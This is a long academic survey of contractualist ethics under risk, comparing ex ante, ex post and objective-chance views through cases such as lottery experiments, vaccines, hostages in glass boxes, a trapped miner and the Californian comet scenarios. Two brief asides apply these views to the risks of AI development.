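Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it seemed to allow schemes that almost everyone finds monstrous. Suppose a government picks 100 people by lot from a population of a million and uses them, against their will, in fatal medical experiments. The results lower everyone else's risk of an early death by one percentage point. Before the draw, the scheme is in everyone's interest, because each person has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed by the experiments and a nearly 1-in-100 chance of being saved by them.

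Frick's answer is the *decomposition test*. If a policy involves several voluntary actions, each action must be justifiable to each person when it is performed. Drawing the names might pass this test, but experimenting on the people drawn does not, because by then the researchers know whom they are about to kill. Each of those people faces certain death, while nobody else gains more than a one-point reduction in risk. So the government may not carry out the scheme, however good it looked before the draw.

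The chancy vaccine passes the test because officials can divide the program into a million injections, each in the child's interest when she receives it, and nobody does anything further to the unlucky children afterwards. James objected to lotteries in which something further is done to the losers by appealing to people's interest in controlling their own bodies. Frick can reach the same verdict without giving that interest special weight.

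Steuwer applies the decomposition test to a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. At an Allied air base in the South Pacific, pilots had only a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. The base could have sent half of them on one-way flights, carrying extra bombs instead of fuel for the return, and spared the other half. Drawing lots to choose who flew would have doubled every pilot's chance of survival, but the base rejected the plan. The test supports the refusal, because after the draw the commanders would have been sending particular pilots to certain death.

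Steuwer then changes the story so that all the pilots take off, and neither they nor their commanders know which planes carry the bombs and too little fuel. When the commanders give the order, each pilot has a 50% chance of survival as far as anyone can tell, so Frick's test no longer forbids the plan. Yet it seems just as bad as before. Steuwer concludes that contractualists should revise the ex ante view so that it protects people who are already doomed, even if nobody can identify them.

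A policy might also get around Frick's test by leaving nobody a later decision to make. Kamm would not let a town rig its ambulance so that the driver can't brake for a pedestrian. But if the rigged ambulance saves more lives overall, it could improve every resident's prospects when the town installs it. Since the driver can't choose whether to brake, there is no later voluntary action for Frick's test to rule out.

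The test also removes one of the ex ante view's attractions. Suikkanen discusses emergencies in which we can save either one person from death or a hundred from a lesser harm such as paralysis. If people choose a general rule before they know which group they will be in, each is far more likely to be among the hundred and so has reason to want a rule that saves the hundred. But rescuers apply the rule when they can already see who faces death, and that person then has the strongest complaint. A contractualist who accepts the decomposition test therefore seems to have to save the one, although everyone would have preferred the other rule beforehand.

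Frick's examples are medical, but his test would clearly apply to AI too. Developers build increasingly capable systems one after another and learn about the dangers as they go. To pass the test, they would have to be able to justify each new system to each person on the evidence they had when they built it, even if AI development as a whole once offered everyone good prospects.

### Kumar and Lenman

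Rahul Kumar and James Lenman also discuss how contractualists should treat risk, and Suikkanen cites both in support of the decomposition test. Kumar and Lenman differ from Frick over what a complaint about risk is based on.

Frick uses the evidence about each person to work out what a policy can be expected to do for her. Kumar, in *Risking and Wronging* (2015), instead understands probability as a frequency. He measures how serious a risk is by how often people in a given position are harmed under a general principle, such as one that permits flying. Everyone has the general population's baseline risk, and some people have an additional risk because they belong to a narrower group, such as those who live beside a runway. This fits well with the idea that complaints belong to standpoints, since we can know how dangerous a standpoint is without knowing who occupies it. But each of us belongs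 to many groups with different accident rates, and somebody has to decide which rate counts.

Kumar's approach provides another objection to the lottery for medical experiments. Suikkanen, following Kumar, says that the victims can complain about their pain and the violation of their autonomy, not only about the risk of being chosen.

Lenman also imagines Jones playing Russian roulette with Smith as the target. The gun doesn't fire, but Smith can still complain that Jones put him in such danger. Lenman's careful lorry driver, who has to answer to the dead child's parents, may have done nothing wrong even though the child died. Lenman is mainly asking whether the agent behaved acceptably, whereas Frick is asking whether the policy was a good bet for the person affected.

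These questions will often have the same answer, and Lenman suggests treating the forward-looking and backward-looking approaches as "complementary rather than necessarily competing". Frick's version is simpler because it uses only one standpoint, whereas Lenman uses two, one of which Fried criticized as unnecessary.

### The hostages in glass boxes

Rüger objects that Frick makes too much depend on whether we can identify the victim. He imagines a version of the selective vaccine. Doctors have tested all the children and found that the vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but their computers break down before they can tell anyone which ones. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, just as with the chancy vaccine. Frick must therefore permit a vaccine that he would forbid if the computers had kept working.

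To show how strange this is, Rüger supposes there are two such vaccines, each of which will fail for a different group of 1,000 children. The officials have no reason to prefer either, so they pick one at random. They then recover its records and learn the names of the children it will fail. Rüger thinks switching to the other vaccine now would be arbitrary, since it would only move the deaths from one group to another. But Frick's method seems to require the switch, because the named children now face certain death while everyone's risk from the other vaccine is still tiny. The method would also give officials who wanted to keep their first choice a reason not to repair the computers.

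In Rüger's main example, a villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and twenty-five of heavy glass. You have to tell him where to shoot. If he shoots at the ordinary box, he will kill the person inside. If he shoots at the heavy boxes, the bullets will bounce off but the flying glass will permanently disfigure all twenty-five people, leaving them at 9.5 on Rüger's scale of 10. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone.

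If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to save her, because she would lose 10 and each of the others would lose only 0.5.

Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and that neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. Each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage's expected level is

25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62.

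If he shoots at the heavy boxes, it is

1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52.

Each hostage therefore has better prospects if the villain shoots at the ordinary box. An ex ante contractualist must let him kill one person to spare twenty-five others a much smaller harm.

Every hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the heavy boxes when there are fewer than twenty of them, and at the ordinary box when there are more. A utilitarian switches targets at the same point, because twenty losses of 0.5 add up to one loss of 10. Rüger regards this as the kind of aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid. Adding more hostages makes nobody's injury worse, so he thinks it shouldn't decide whether someone dies.

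Frick's reply would be that we are "counting the numbers without aggregating". The more heavy boxes there are, the less likely it is that any particular hostage is in the ordinary one, and each hostage can care about this for her own sake. If you asked them one by one, each could tell you to have the villain shoot at the ordinary box without considering anyone else. This seems to me<br>

 a fair answer to the charge of aggregation.

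It is a weaker answer to the complaint that opaque glass shouldn't change what you owe to the person behind it. Jeff McMahan and Tom Sinclair suggested to Rüger that an ex ante contractualist could deny that the gamble is in everyone's interest, since the person already in the ordinary box is certain to die if the villain shoots at it. Rüger points out that Frick can't say this, because the same reasoning would condemn the vaccine that Frick allows when a test to identify the victims costs too much. Those children's fates are also already settled.

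### The trapped miner

Frick defends giving some identified people priority over statistical ones. In his example, a mineshaft has collapsed on a miner named Gareth, who will die within days unless his rescuers spend all their available funds on saving him. They could instead spend the money on safety improvements that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of the mine's 100 other workers. On average, the improvements would save two lives.

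Frick again starts with a case involving only one other miner. If the choice were between saving Gareth from almost certain death and lowering that miner's risk from 3% to 1%, we should obviously save Gareth. Each of the 100 miners has the same claim as that one miner would have. Because their claims can't be combined, Gareth's is still the strongest, and we should rescue him.

Governments face a similar choice when they decide how to spend money on HIV. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argue that all lives have equal worth, so there is no moral reason to favor treating people who already have AIDS if prevention would save more lives. Frick disputes this in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* (2015). He adds that governments can't escape the problem by pointing to early treatment, a promising approach that also helps to prevent the disease.

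Rüger replies that Gareth has the strongest claim because he is in by far the greatest danger, not because we know his name, so the argument about him doesn't show that identified people matter more. In the case of the opaque boxes, all the hostages are in equal danger, so the argument can't explain why Zeta should get more protection when we can see her. Rüger is right, but this also makes Frick's verdict on Gareth easier to accept, since favoring people in great danger is more attractive than favoring people whose names we happen to know. Statistical victims still do badly, because each has only a weak claim, no matter how many there are.

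Frick thinks ex post contractualists make the opposite mistake and have to abandon Gareth, since two deaths outweigh one. Rüger disagrees because two deaths are only the average, and he calculates that the chance of at least two is about 60%. An ex post contractualist can take that uncertainty into account and may still rescue Gareth.

### Contractualism as one part of morality

The case becomes much harder for Frick when more people work at the mine. With 1,000 other miners, the safety improvements would save about 20 lives, and with a million they would save about 20,000. Each miner's risk falls by only two percentage points, so an ex ante contractualist must still rescue Gareth. Frick admits that even with 1,000 miners this "goes too far".

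Frick responds by claiming less for contractualism. Scanlon limited the theory to what people owe to one another, but thought it explained all of that subject. Frick thinks it explains only part. In his view, we should consider both whether we can justify a policy to each person and how it affects people's well-being in general. We may owe it to Gareth to rescue him and yet be right, all things considered, to save 20,000 others. Frick leaves open how many expected deaths it takes to outweigh Gareth's claim.

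If Frick is right, a policy could also be wrong even if nobody can reasonably reject it. Suppose developing AI carried some risk of human extinction but left every living person better off in expectation. On Frick's view, perhaps nobody alive would have a complaint, but that would not settle whether the developers may go ahead, because there could be other objections, such as the loss of all future generations. This is an inference from his pluralism, which he introduced to handle the miners case.

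To Rüger, Frick seems to appeal to utilitarianism whenever his own theory gives the wrong answer. Here Frick relies on aggregation, as Fried had predicted contractualists would. Rüger adds that ex post contractualists could make the same move by saying that in principle we owe the luckless children the paralyzing vaccine, but that a million paralyzed legs are too much harm. If both sides may do this, Frick can no longer use Mass Vaccination to show that his opponents are committed to the wrong choice. Rüger also suspects that a theory with so many exceptions is not very informative.

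That last criticism seems too harsh. Many people would agree both that Gareth has a special claim and that 20,000 deaths outweigh it, and a theory with two principles can explain why. But Rüger is right that the second principle doesn't help with the opaque boxes. Killing one hostage reduces well-being by 10 units and disfiguring twenty-five reduces it by 12.5, so shooting at the ordinary box is also better for general well-being. Frick has to accept that verdict or change how he assesses each hostage's prospects.

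## The ex post view: judge a policy by what happens to those who lose

In Rüger's case of the opaque boxes, an ex ante contractualist lets the villain kill one hostage because nobody can tell which hostage it will be. Ex post contractualists think this ignorance makes no difference to what we owe the person who dies. Scanlon originally held the ex post view, and his early arguments are still a good introduction to it.

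### Scanlon and the Losers

Scanlon first set out his theory in "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). There he criticized an argument usually credited to the economist John Harsanyi. According to this argument, a rational person choosing principles for a society in which they had an equal chance of being anyone would choose the principles that maximize average well-being.

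Scanlon imagines a principle of this kind that leaves a few people, the Losers, extremely badly off, when under some alternative nobody would be nearly so badly off. The Losers seem to have a reasonable complaint. Its strength depends on how badly off they are in absolute terms and on how much the alternative would improve their position. We have to weigh their complaint against those of people who would do worse under the alternative, so the Losers don't always win. But contractualists look first at whoever would do worst under a principle, since that person is the most likely to have good grounds for rejecting it.

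Scanlon's objection to Harsanyi carries over to risky policies, though the essay is not about them. Someone who might turn out to be anybody treats other people's lives as "just so many different possibilities" for herself, so she may accept a gamble with a terrible losing position because she will probably not end up in it. Scanlon would have her ask, for each position, whether she could reasonably reject the principle if she were in it, so he gives his contractors full knowledge of their situations. He also likes Rawls's remark about designing a society in which your enemy will choose your place, because it makes you think hard about the worst place. The children who die after Frick's chancy vaccine look very much like Losers, although in their case the ignorance about who will lose is real.

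In his 1998 book, Scanlon applied the idea to risk and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explicitly favored ex post justification. As Suikkanen describes the procedure, we imagine worlds that are just like ours except that people have adopted different moral principles, and we follow everyone's life in each. People may then object to a principle because of the burdens it has actually caused them. Even at this stage, Scanlon didn't want to forbid every dangerous activity. He allowed people to build transmission towers, for example.

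Scanlon changed his view of risk during a debate about responsibility. He thinks people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, which helps to explain why someone who ignores a fair warning may have to bear the consequences. In the stock example, a city removes hazardous waste and warns everyone to stay indoors. The warnings make one resident curious, so she climbs over the barriers and damages her lungs. Alex Voorhoeve had raised an objection to Scanlon's account. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon answered that the problem lay in how contractualists deal with risk, and argued that the risk of harm should sometimes count ex ante. The curious resident suggests why this might help. The warnings turned out to do her only harm, but beforehand they were good protection for a person in her position.

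Scanlon did not say that risk should always count ex ante, so he has not fully adopted Frick's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes most contractualists, including Scanlon, as now favoring either the ex ante view or a mixture of the ex ante and ex post views. His 1982 and 1998 statements therefore no longer represent his position on risk, and other philosophers have had to work out the ex post view in detail.

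### Dust, Wheel and Guns

In *Risking Life and Limb*, Michael Otsuka argues that we should discount a complaint against a harm by the chance that *someone* will suffer it, rather than by each particular person's chance. Steuwer retells three of the cases behind this proposal.

In all of them, a comet is bringing a pathogen to the American Midwest that will kill millions of people unless the government acts. It has two ways of saving them, each with a bad side effect. One releases a hazard over Florida, where a man named Bob Johnson will lose a leg. The other endangers the forty million people of California, in a different way in each case:

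- In *Dust*, a cloud drifts over the state and kills exactly one Californian, who has a genetic predisposition to react to it. Nobody can find out who this is.
- In *Wheel*, a giant roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball that kills exactly one Californian. The wheel is truly random, so nothing about the present settles whom the ball will hit.
- In *Guns*, an automated weapons system shoots down the comet but also has a gun pointing at each Californian. Each gun has a one in forty million chance of firing, independently of the others.

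As far as anybody knows, each Californian's risk of death is one in forty million in all three cases. People take risks of about this size when they cross a road or cook with gas. Bob's loss is serious and certain, so an ex ante contractualist who goes by the available evidence must spare his leg and put Californians at risk in each case.

Otsuka thinks that we should let Bob lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel. He can't justify this just by adding up forty million tiny complaints, because adding up the football viewers' complaints would then justify leaving Jones in agony. But no viewer suffers the viewers' combined irritation, whereas in Dust the small risks add up to a death that one real person will suffer. The government just doesn't know who she is. If it did, it would plainly have to save her life at the cost of Bob's leg, and it is hard to see why she should die because of its ignorance.

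Wheel is a harder case because it is not yet settled who will die. If the government chooses Florida, the wheel won't spin, and there may be no fact about whom the ball would have hit. Otsuka accepts that a victim's identity can be unknowable in this way, but thinks this hardly weakens the case for preventing the greater harm. Steuwer disagrees, objecting that nobody could ever tell Bob for whose sake he had lost his leg.

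Steuwer also points out that each Californian would have to accept a small risk for Bob's benefit if the decision were hers. She would have to call an ambulance to save his leg even if there were a tiny chance that the ambulance would skid and kill her. If she may not put her own safety first, he argues, she can hardly complain that a neutral government didn't do so for her. This is a good argument about any one Californian, but an ex post contractualist can reply that the government is in effect making forty million of these ambulance calls at once, and that someone will die as a result.

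In Guns the number of deaths is uncertain too. The chance that no gun fires is

(1 − 1/40,000,000)^40,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

so the chance of at least one death is about 63%. The chance of at least two is 26%, and of at least three, 8%. Steuwer shows how an ex post contractualist can turn these figures into complaints. For every possible outcome, we rank the Californians from worst off to best off, using some further rule to break ties. "The worst-off Californian" then names a role that different people fill in different outcomes. Whoever fills it has a 63% chance of dying, the second worst-off has a 26% chance, and so on down the list. If we add up all these chances, we get one, which is the expected number of deaths.

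Otsuka's rule therefore gives the complaint against the guns 63% of the weight of a complaint against certain death. On the scale that Rüger used for the vaccines, death counts for 10 points and a paralyzed leg for 2. If losing a leg is about as bad as having a paralyzed one, the complaint against the guns outweighs Bob's by roughly 6.3 to 2, and he still loses his leg. If the complaint were instead discounted by a single Californian's own chance of being killed, it would be worth only a quarter of a millionth of a point.

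Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, gives a more exact rule. For each possible outcome of an option, we find the strongest complaint that any one person would have, and then average these complaints, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. We may choose one option over another if its expected strongest complaint is no greater than the other's. In the opaque-boxes case, somebody loses 10 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, whoever is inside, while nobody loses more than 0.5 if he shoots at the heavy ones. The rule therefore protects the person in the ordinary box, as Rüger wanted.

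This rule is not very sensitive to the number of deaths. If each gun were ten times as likely to fire, the expected number of deaths would rise from one to ten, but the chance of at least one death would rise only from 63% to just under 100%. The expected strongest complaint would rise from 6.3 to about 10 and could go no higher, even if the guns killed thousands. Otsuka seems to want the numbers to matter more, since he says that not knowing how many people will die doesn't undermine the case for preventing the greatest expected harm.

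Victor Tadros defends giving special weight to the first death. In his example, as Steuwer reports it, one option is certain to kill exactly one person. The other has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing two, so the expected number of deaths is the same. Tadros prefers the option that might have no victim, because two people's deaths are separate losses and nobody suffers a double loss. Steuwer replies that if we consider each death separately, it should matter just as much when other people die too. He thinks ex post contractualists should regard the two options as equally good, though his own Gas case, in which all the Californians die or none do, shows how hard it is for them to do so consistently.

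### Four ways to count a victim who may not exist

The simplest form of the ex post view, which critics find easiest to attack, gives a possible victim's complaint its full weight however unlikely the harm is. Even if only one Californian had a gun pointing at her, with the same one in forty million chance of firing, her possible death would outweigh Bob's certain loss of a leg, and nobody would be permitted to call him an ambulance.

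Sophia Reibetanz Moreau gives the complaint its full weight only when there is sure to be a victim. She would side with the victim in Dust and Wheel. In Guns, where perhaps nobody will die, she would judge by each person's own small risk of dying and spare Bob's leg.

Steuwer objects, as Otsuka had before him, that so much cannot depend on whether harm is certain. If a coin toss will benefit one person and harm another, with heads or tails deciding which, somebody is sure to lose, so the loser's complaint counts in full. But a coin can land on its edge. If nobody is harmed when it does, harm is no longer certain, and we should apparently go by what was in both people's interests before the toss. That possibility is too remote to make such a difference. Frick's chancy vaccine raises the same problem, since there is a tiny chance that every child will survive. Reibetanz Moreau could say that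 this is close enough to certainty, but she would need to explain why a complaint drops from the full weight of a death to a thousandth of it as soon as the probability that someone will die falls below some threshold.

There is no such line on Otsuka's proposal. As the chance that somebody will die goes down, the complaint gets weaker by the same proportion, and a coin that might land on its edge is treated almost exactly like one that can't.<br>

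Sune Holm separates wrong actions from wrong decisions, and bases an action's wrongness on the fact that someone will die rather than on the probability of death. If a child dies after officials give out the chancy vaccine, the death makes giving it wrong. The officials' near certainty that a child would die is a reason to decide against giving it, but doesn't make the action wrong.

Holm uses this distinction against Frick's argument that a luckless child has no stronger complaint than Clara. Holm can accept that claim, because Clara may also have a full-strength complaint if she dies. Only someone who already discounts complaints by people's prior chances would deny this. Holm also finds it less obvious than Frick does that giving Clara the vaccine is right.

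A drawback is that luck partly determines whether people act wrongly. If the government chooses the guns and none of them fires, on this view it has done nothing wrong, though it may have made a wrong decision. Steuwer thinks a standard based on the facts doesn't help someone who has to choose. Holm can say that we choose by probabilities, but then he needs a rule for cases such as Guns, and it is hard to see what he would use other than something like Otsuka's.

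The table shows which state the government should endanger under each version. For comparison, the last row gives the ex ante view that bases complaints on the available evidence about each person.

| How the complaint counts | Dust | Wheel | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full, if someone might die | Florida | Florida | Florida |
| In full, but only if someone is certain to die | Florida | Florida | California |
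| Discounted by the chance that someone will die | Florida | Florida | Florida |
| In full, if someone will in fact die | Florida | Florida | Depends on whether a gun would fire |
| Discounted by each person's own chance | California | California | California |

### Deciding as you would with full information

The ex post view would be weaker if it rested only on intuitions about thought experiments involving roulette wheels. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) tries to derive something close to the view from a principle of rational choice.

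In one example, two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind. A stranger named Teresa can produce only one of two medicines, which she would give to both boys. On a scale where full sight is worth 1, the first medicine leaves each boy at 0.8, able to read newsprint only with difficulty. The second gives one boy perfect sight and leaves the other at 0.65, able to make out basic shapes only from close up. Each boy has an equal chance of getting perfect sight from the second medicine.

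| Medicine | Boy | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal | Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Risky | Bill | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine is better for each boy in expectation, so ex ante Pareto recommends it. But suppose Teresa found out that Adam would be the lucky one. She would then be choosing between the equal medicine, which gives each boy 0.8, and the risky one, which gives Adam 1 and Bill 0.65. Teresa gives extra weight to people who are worse off, so she would choose the equal medicine. She would choose it for the same reason if she found out that Bill would be lucky. She therefore already knows that she would choose the equal medicine whichever boy would be lucky, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now.

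The defender of ex ante Pareto will say that a guardian who cared only about Adam would accept the gamble, and so would one who cared only about Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardians agree only because they know too little. A better guardian would know what was going to happen to his boy, and two such guardians would disagree. Teresa would side with the one whose boy was about to lose. If she could easily find out who would lose, she would have to, and she couldn't excuse herself to Bill by saying that his guardian had been ignorant too.

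Frick presumably agrees with that last point, since he seems to excuse officials from testing the children only when the test is expensive. He disagrees with Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve about what the officials should do when they can't get the information. Frick thinks they should do the best they can for each child on the evidence they have. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that evidence includes the fact that some child's interests will conflict with the others'.

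Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines an adviser who knows everything and shares your values. You would follow this adviser's recommendation, so if you can work out what it would be, you should follow it without asking. His example is a change in the climate that will either help people near the poles and hurt people near the equator, or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution of well-being will be much worse than if the climate had stayed the same. Yet beforehand, each person might have as much to gain as to lose, so someone who looks only at individual prospects would call the change harmless.

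The argument also gives ex post contractualists an answer to Frick's series of children. With Clara alone, we can't predict whether a fully informed guardian would object, because that depends on whether she will survive. The principle gives no guidance when only one person's interests are at stake, so we may gamble on her behalf. With a million children, we can be practically sure that some informed guardian would object, though we can't tell which. Lengthening the series therefore makes a difference, even though each child's prospects stay the same. Steuwer thinks this is the best reply ex post contractualists have. He accepts it when the victims' genes have already settled their fate, but not when the outcome is truly random, because then even a guardian who knew every fact about a child couldn't foresee her death.

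However, this principle does not strictly apply to Frick's case. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve require that Teresa would make the same choice in *every* possible state of the world, and there is a remote possibility that all the children will survive the chancy vaccine, in which case the officials would have been right to choose it. In Guns, the corresponding probability is 37%.

Fleurbaey's earlier paper can fill the gap, because it provides a way to score each outcome. We ask what level of well-being, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution, and then take the average of these scores, weighted by probability. Suppose, for illustration, that Teresa thinks a result of 1 and 0.65 is as good as 0.75 for each boy. The risky medicine then scores 0.75 and the equal medicine 0.8. If the risky medicine also had some chance of restoring both boys' sight completely, she should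 switch to it only once that chance exceeded 20%, since

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8.

A very small chance that nobody will lose therefore makes very little difference, as the example of the coin landing on its edge seemed to require.

Contractualists can't simply take over Teresa's verdict, because she is an egalitarian. The risky medicine leaves the unlucky boy 0.15 worse off than the equal one would, and the lucky boy 0.2 better off. If we compare only their gains and losses, the lucky boy has the stronger complaint, and the comparison favors the risky medicine even with full information. To side with the unlucky boy, a contractualist has to give weight to how badly off he would be, as Scanlon did for the Losers in the 1982 essay. Frick's vaccines don't raise this difficulty, because a child who dies loses 8 on Rüger's scale and the others gain only 2 each.

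One might also object that Teresa ignores the fair chance of full sight that the unlucky boy received. Philosophers disagree about whether such a chance has any value apart from preventing favoritism. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that if it does, Teresa should include it in her description of the outcomes. She then has to decide whether an outcome in which one boy sees perfectly and the other does badly after having a fair chance is better than one in which both are considerably impaired. The fair chance might make the first outcome better. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve insist that an unrealized chance doesn't compensate a person for the well-being he has missed.

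Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve took their problem from a 2009 decision by the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, which recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Yet screening would have greatly helped some of the women who had undiagnosed cancer and would otherwise be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve suggest that officials could move money from services that help every woman a little to reducing false alarms, until the test was no longer a bad bet for the patient. They don't think doctors should recommend the test while it is a bad bet. Each woman's overall prospects might be slightly worse after the change, but fewer women would die early. Officials would have a reason to make it if they are responsible for a fair distribution of health as well as for each woman's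 prospects.

### Does the ex post view ban flying?

Fried's objection that somebody can veto almost any useful activity still needs an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man who benefits from cars all his life, until a careful driver kills him while he is walking his dog. He has lost more than any single driver would have from a ban, so it seems he can reject any principle that permits driving.

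Otsuka's discounting hardly helps here. It weakens the complaint against one careful drive, because that drive will probably not kill anybody. But when a whole country drives or flies for years, somebody will almost certainly die, so the complaint against the practice keeps nearly its full weight.

Steuwer illustrates the problem with a vaccine. Without it, all forty million Californians will catch a disease that makes them limp for two months. The vaccine prevents this but kills one person in four million, so we should expect it to kill about ten. Americans are more than twenty-two times as likely to be struck by lightning in their lifetime as to die from this vaccine. Most people would allow the vaccine, but an ex post contractualist who compares one death with one person's limp cannot.

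The reply that bans also cause deaths works well for ambulances but poorly for holiday flights. It doesn't work for the vaccine, because the vaccine prevents a limp, not deaths.

Holm is willing to accept part of the conclusion. He suspects that ex post contractualists will not share Frick's intuition that we may inoculate people against a nonfatal disease when we know the inoculations will kill someone. For them, it matters morally that somebody is sure to die, and Holm does not try to show that such a program is better than sacrificing an identified person. But he does want ex post contractualists to permit aviation. If the certainty of a death counts so heavily against the vaccine, it ought to count against aviation as well, unless aviation is different because some people would die without it.

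Holm also objects that Frick may have to allow policies far riskier than any we allow now, and that Frick never explains how to compare a small chance of death with a paralyzed leg. Both objections are fair reasons to doubt the ex ante view, but they don't make it more plausible that using the vaccine is wrong.

A more promising reply uses Scanlon's recent view that the reasons against rejecting a principle can add up. Forty million people limping for two months amounts to more than six million years of limping. If a limp is serious enough to be relevant when lives are at stake, perhaps none of the ten victims could reasonably insist that everyone else go through it. Scanlon has not applied his view to this case, and a contractualist who did would give up the strict one-to-one comparison of people. The ex post verdict on Frick's vaccines also came from that comparison, so she would have to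 check whether a million paralyzed legs now outweigh about a thousand deaths.

The ex post view has an advantage in explaining compensation after an accident. If the dog walker's loss gives him a complaint even though driving was a good bet for him, that complaint easily explains why we might owe his family something. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists have trouble explaining why we should compensate the victims of useful but risky practices.

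### The counties and the state

Steuwer thinks the ex post view's verdicts also depend on how many people a decision covers. In his *Water* case, a pollutant in the groundwater will make every Californian lose the little finger of the right hand. A chemical can neutralize the pollutant but gives each person an independent, truly random one in forty million chance of death. Each county has its own water system and decides for itself whether to use the chemical.

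Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, so the chance that the chemical will kill at least one of them is slightly over 1%. Suppose that losing a little finger is 2% as bad as dying. Under Otsuka's discounting rule, the complaint against the chemical is then weaker than the complaint against losing a finger, so the county may use it. Every other county of this size may use it too, and larger counties could split the decision among local authorities. But if the state government decides for everyone, the chance of at least one death is 63%, and the complaint against the chemical is far stronger than the one against losing a finger. With these numbers, the verdict changes once a decision covers more than about 800,000 people.

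Every Californian faces the same risk and keeps the same finger whether the counties or the state decides. Steuwer finds it absurd that the state would act unjustifiably by doing what every county could justifiably do. He asks whom the state would wrong, since no one in any county had a complaint that could stop the chemical there.

An ex post contractualist might answer that contractualists judge general principles, not individual decisions. A principle that lets every county use the chemical has a 63% chance of killing someone, just as a decision by the state would, so neither the counties nor the state may use it. This removes the inconsistency, but it makes the problem about aviation worse. A principle that permits small risks will apply to enormous numbers of people over many years, so somebody will almost certainly die under it. If we judge one county's use of the chemical by the combined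 risk from all the counties, we presumably have to judge one careful drive by the combined risk from all driving.

Holm published his defense before Steuwer described this case, but his distinction between actions and decisions offers another reply. Suppose the chemical would in fact kill one person in Santa Barbara and nobody anywhere else. Then using it there is wrong because it would kill her, whether the county or the state does it, and a statewide release is wrong only for the same reason. Holm can therefore say who is wronged. But the officials don't know there will be a victim when they decide. If they go by the chance that someone will die, the county will still decide to use the chemical and the state will decide not to.

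The trouble arises because Otsuka's rule counts the two sides of the choice differently. When a decision covers more people, the chemical is more likely to kill someone, but it also saves more fingers. It saves forty million fingers for each expected death, whether a county or the whole state decides. Under Otsuka's rule, the complaint against the chemical grows with the chance of a death, while the complaint against not using it is never more than the loss of one person's finger. A contractualist could treat the two sides alike by adding up the fingers, which would be aggregation, or by going back to each person's own chance of death, which is the same in every county.

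## Views in between: which probabilities and which descriptions of people count

A contractualist who relies on each person's own chance of death still has to say which chance counts. In Dust, every Californian has a tiny chance of dying as far as anyone can tell, but in fact the one with the genetic predisposition is certain to die and everybody else is safe. Steuwer thinks complaints should depend on the danger people are really in, even if nobody knows who is in danger.

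### Settled fates and real chances

Epistemic risk reflects our ignorance of a settled fact, while objective risk reflects real chance in the world. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the objective chance of heads is one half. Once the coin has landed under her hand, we may still say the odds are even, but we are then describing only our ignorance of how it landed.

Steuwer calls his view objective ex ante contractualism. Like Frick, he assesses complaints before the outcome and requires each complaint to belong to one particular person. Unlike Frick, he discounts complaints only by objective chance, and he thinks nobody needs to be able to identify that person. A description is enough if it picks out the same person whatever happens after we act. "The Californian with the predisposition" is such a description, because she had the predisposition before the government decided anything. In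 Wheel, "the Californian whom the ball will hit" is not, because the ball could still hit anyone.

So in Dust the government must protect the unnamed Californian and let Bob Johnson lose his leg. In Wheel and Guns it should spare Bob's leg, because each Californian's real chance of death is tiny. Neither Frick nor any of the ex post contractualists gives both answers.

To defend it, Steuwer imagines three speeches that a president might give after choosing to endanger California. They address:

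- Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, born on June 1, 1975, who is going to die;
- the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever that may be;
- the Californian who is going to die, whoever that turns out to be.

In each speech the president says that she is deeply sorry, that other complaints outweighed this person's, and that she believes the measure is justifiable to this person too.

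Frick thinks it matters whether the president can identify Charlotte or knows only that somebody has the predisposition. Steuwer disagrees, arguing that contractualists ask whether an act is justifiable to a person, not whether anyone has justified it to her, and that they already count complaints nobody will ever voice. Since they already idealize this much, he sees no reason for them to stop at the limits of what we know. Charlotte's name and birthday would help the president find her, but they add nothing to our understanding of her predicament.

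The speech to whoever turns out to die is different, because the president addresses nobody in particular when giving it. Its audience is a compound of many people, each of whom dies in some possible future. An ex post contractualist might compare it to a note that a tenant leaves for whoever moves in next, but if the president spares California, nobody dies and the speech has no audience. Steuwer adds that whether an act is justifiable can't depend on whether the president goes through with it. This is a real difficulty for contractualists, who want every reason to belong to someone. It is less clear that this difficulty makes a death that is certain to happen matter less than a lost leg.

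### The doomed and the luckless

Frick called the victims of the selective vaccine "doomed" and those of the chancy vaccine "luckless". Steuwer calls a victim doomed if her fate was already settled when somebody acted, and luckless if she had a real chance of escaping.

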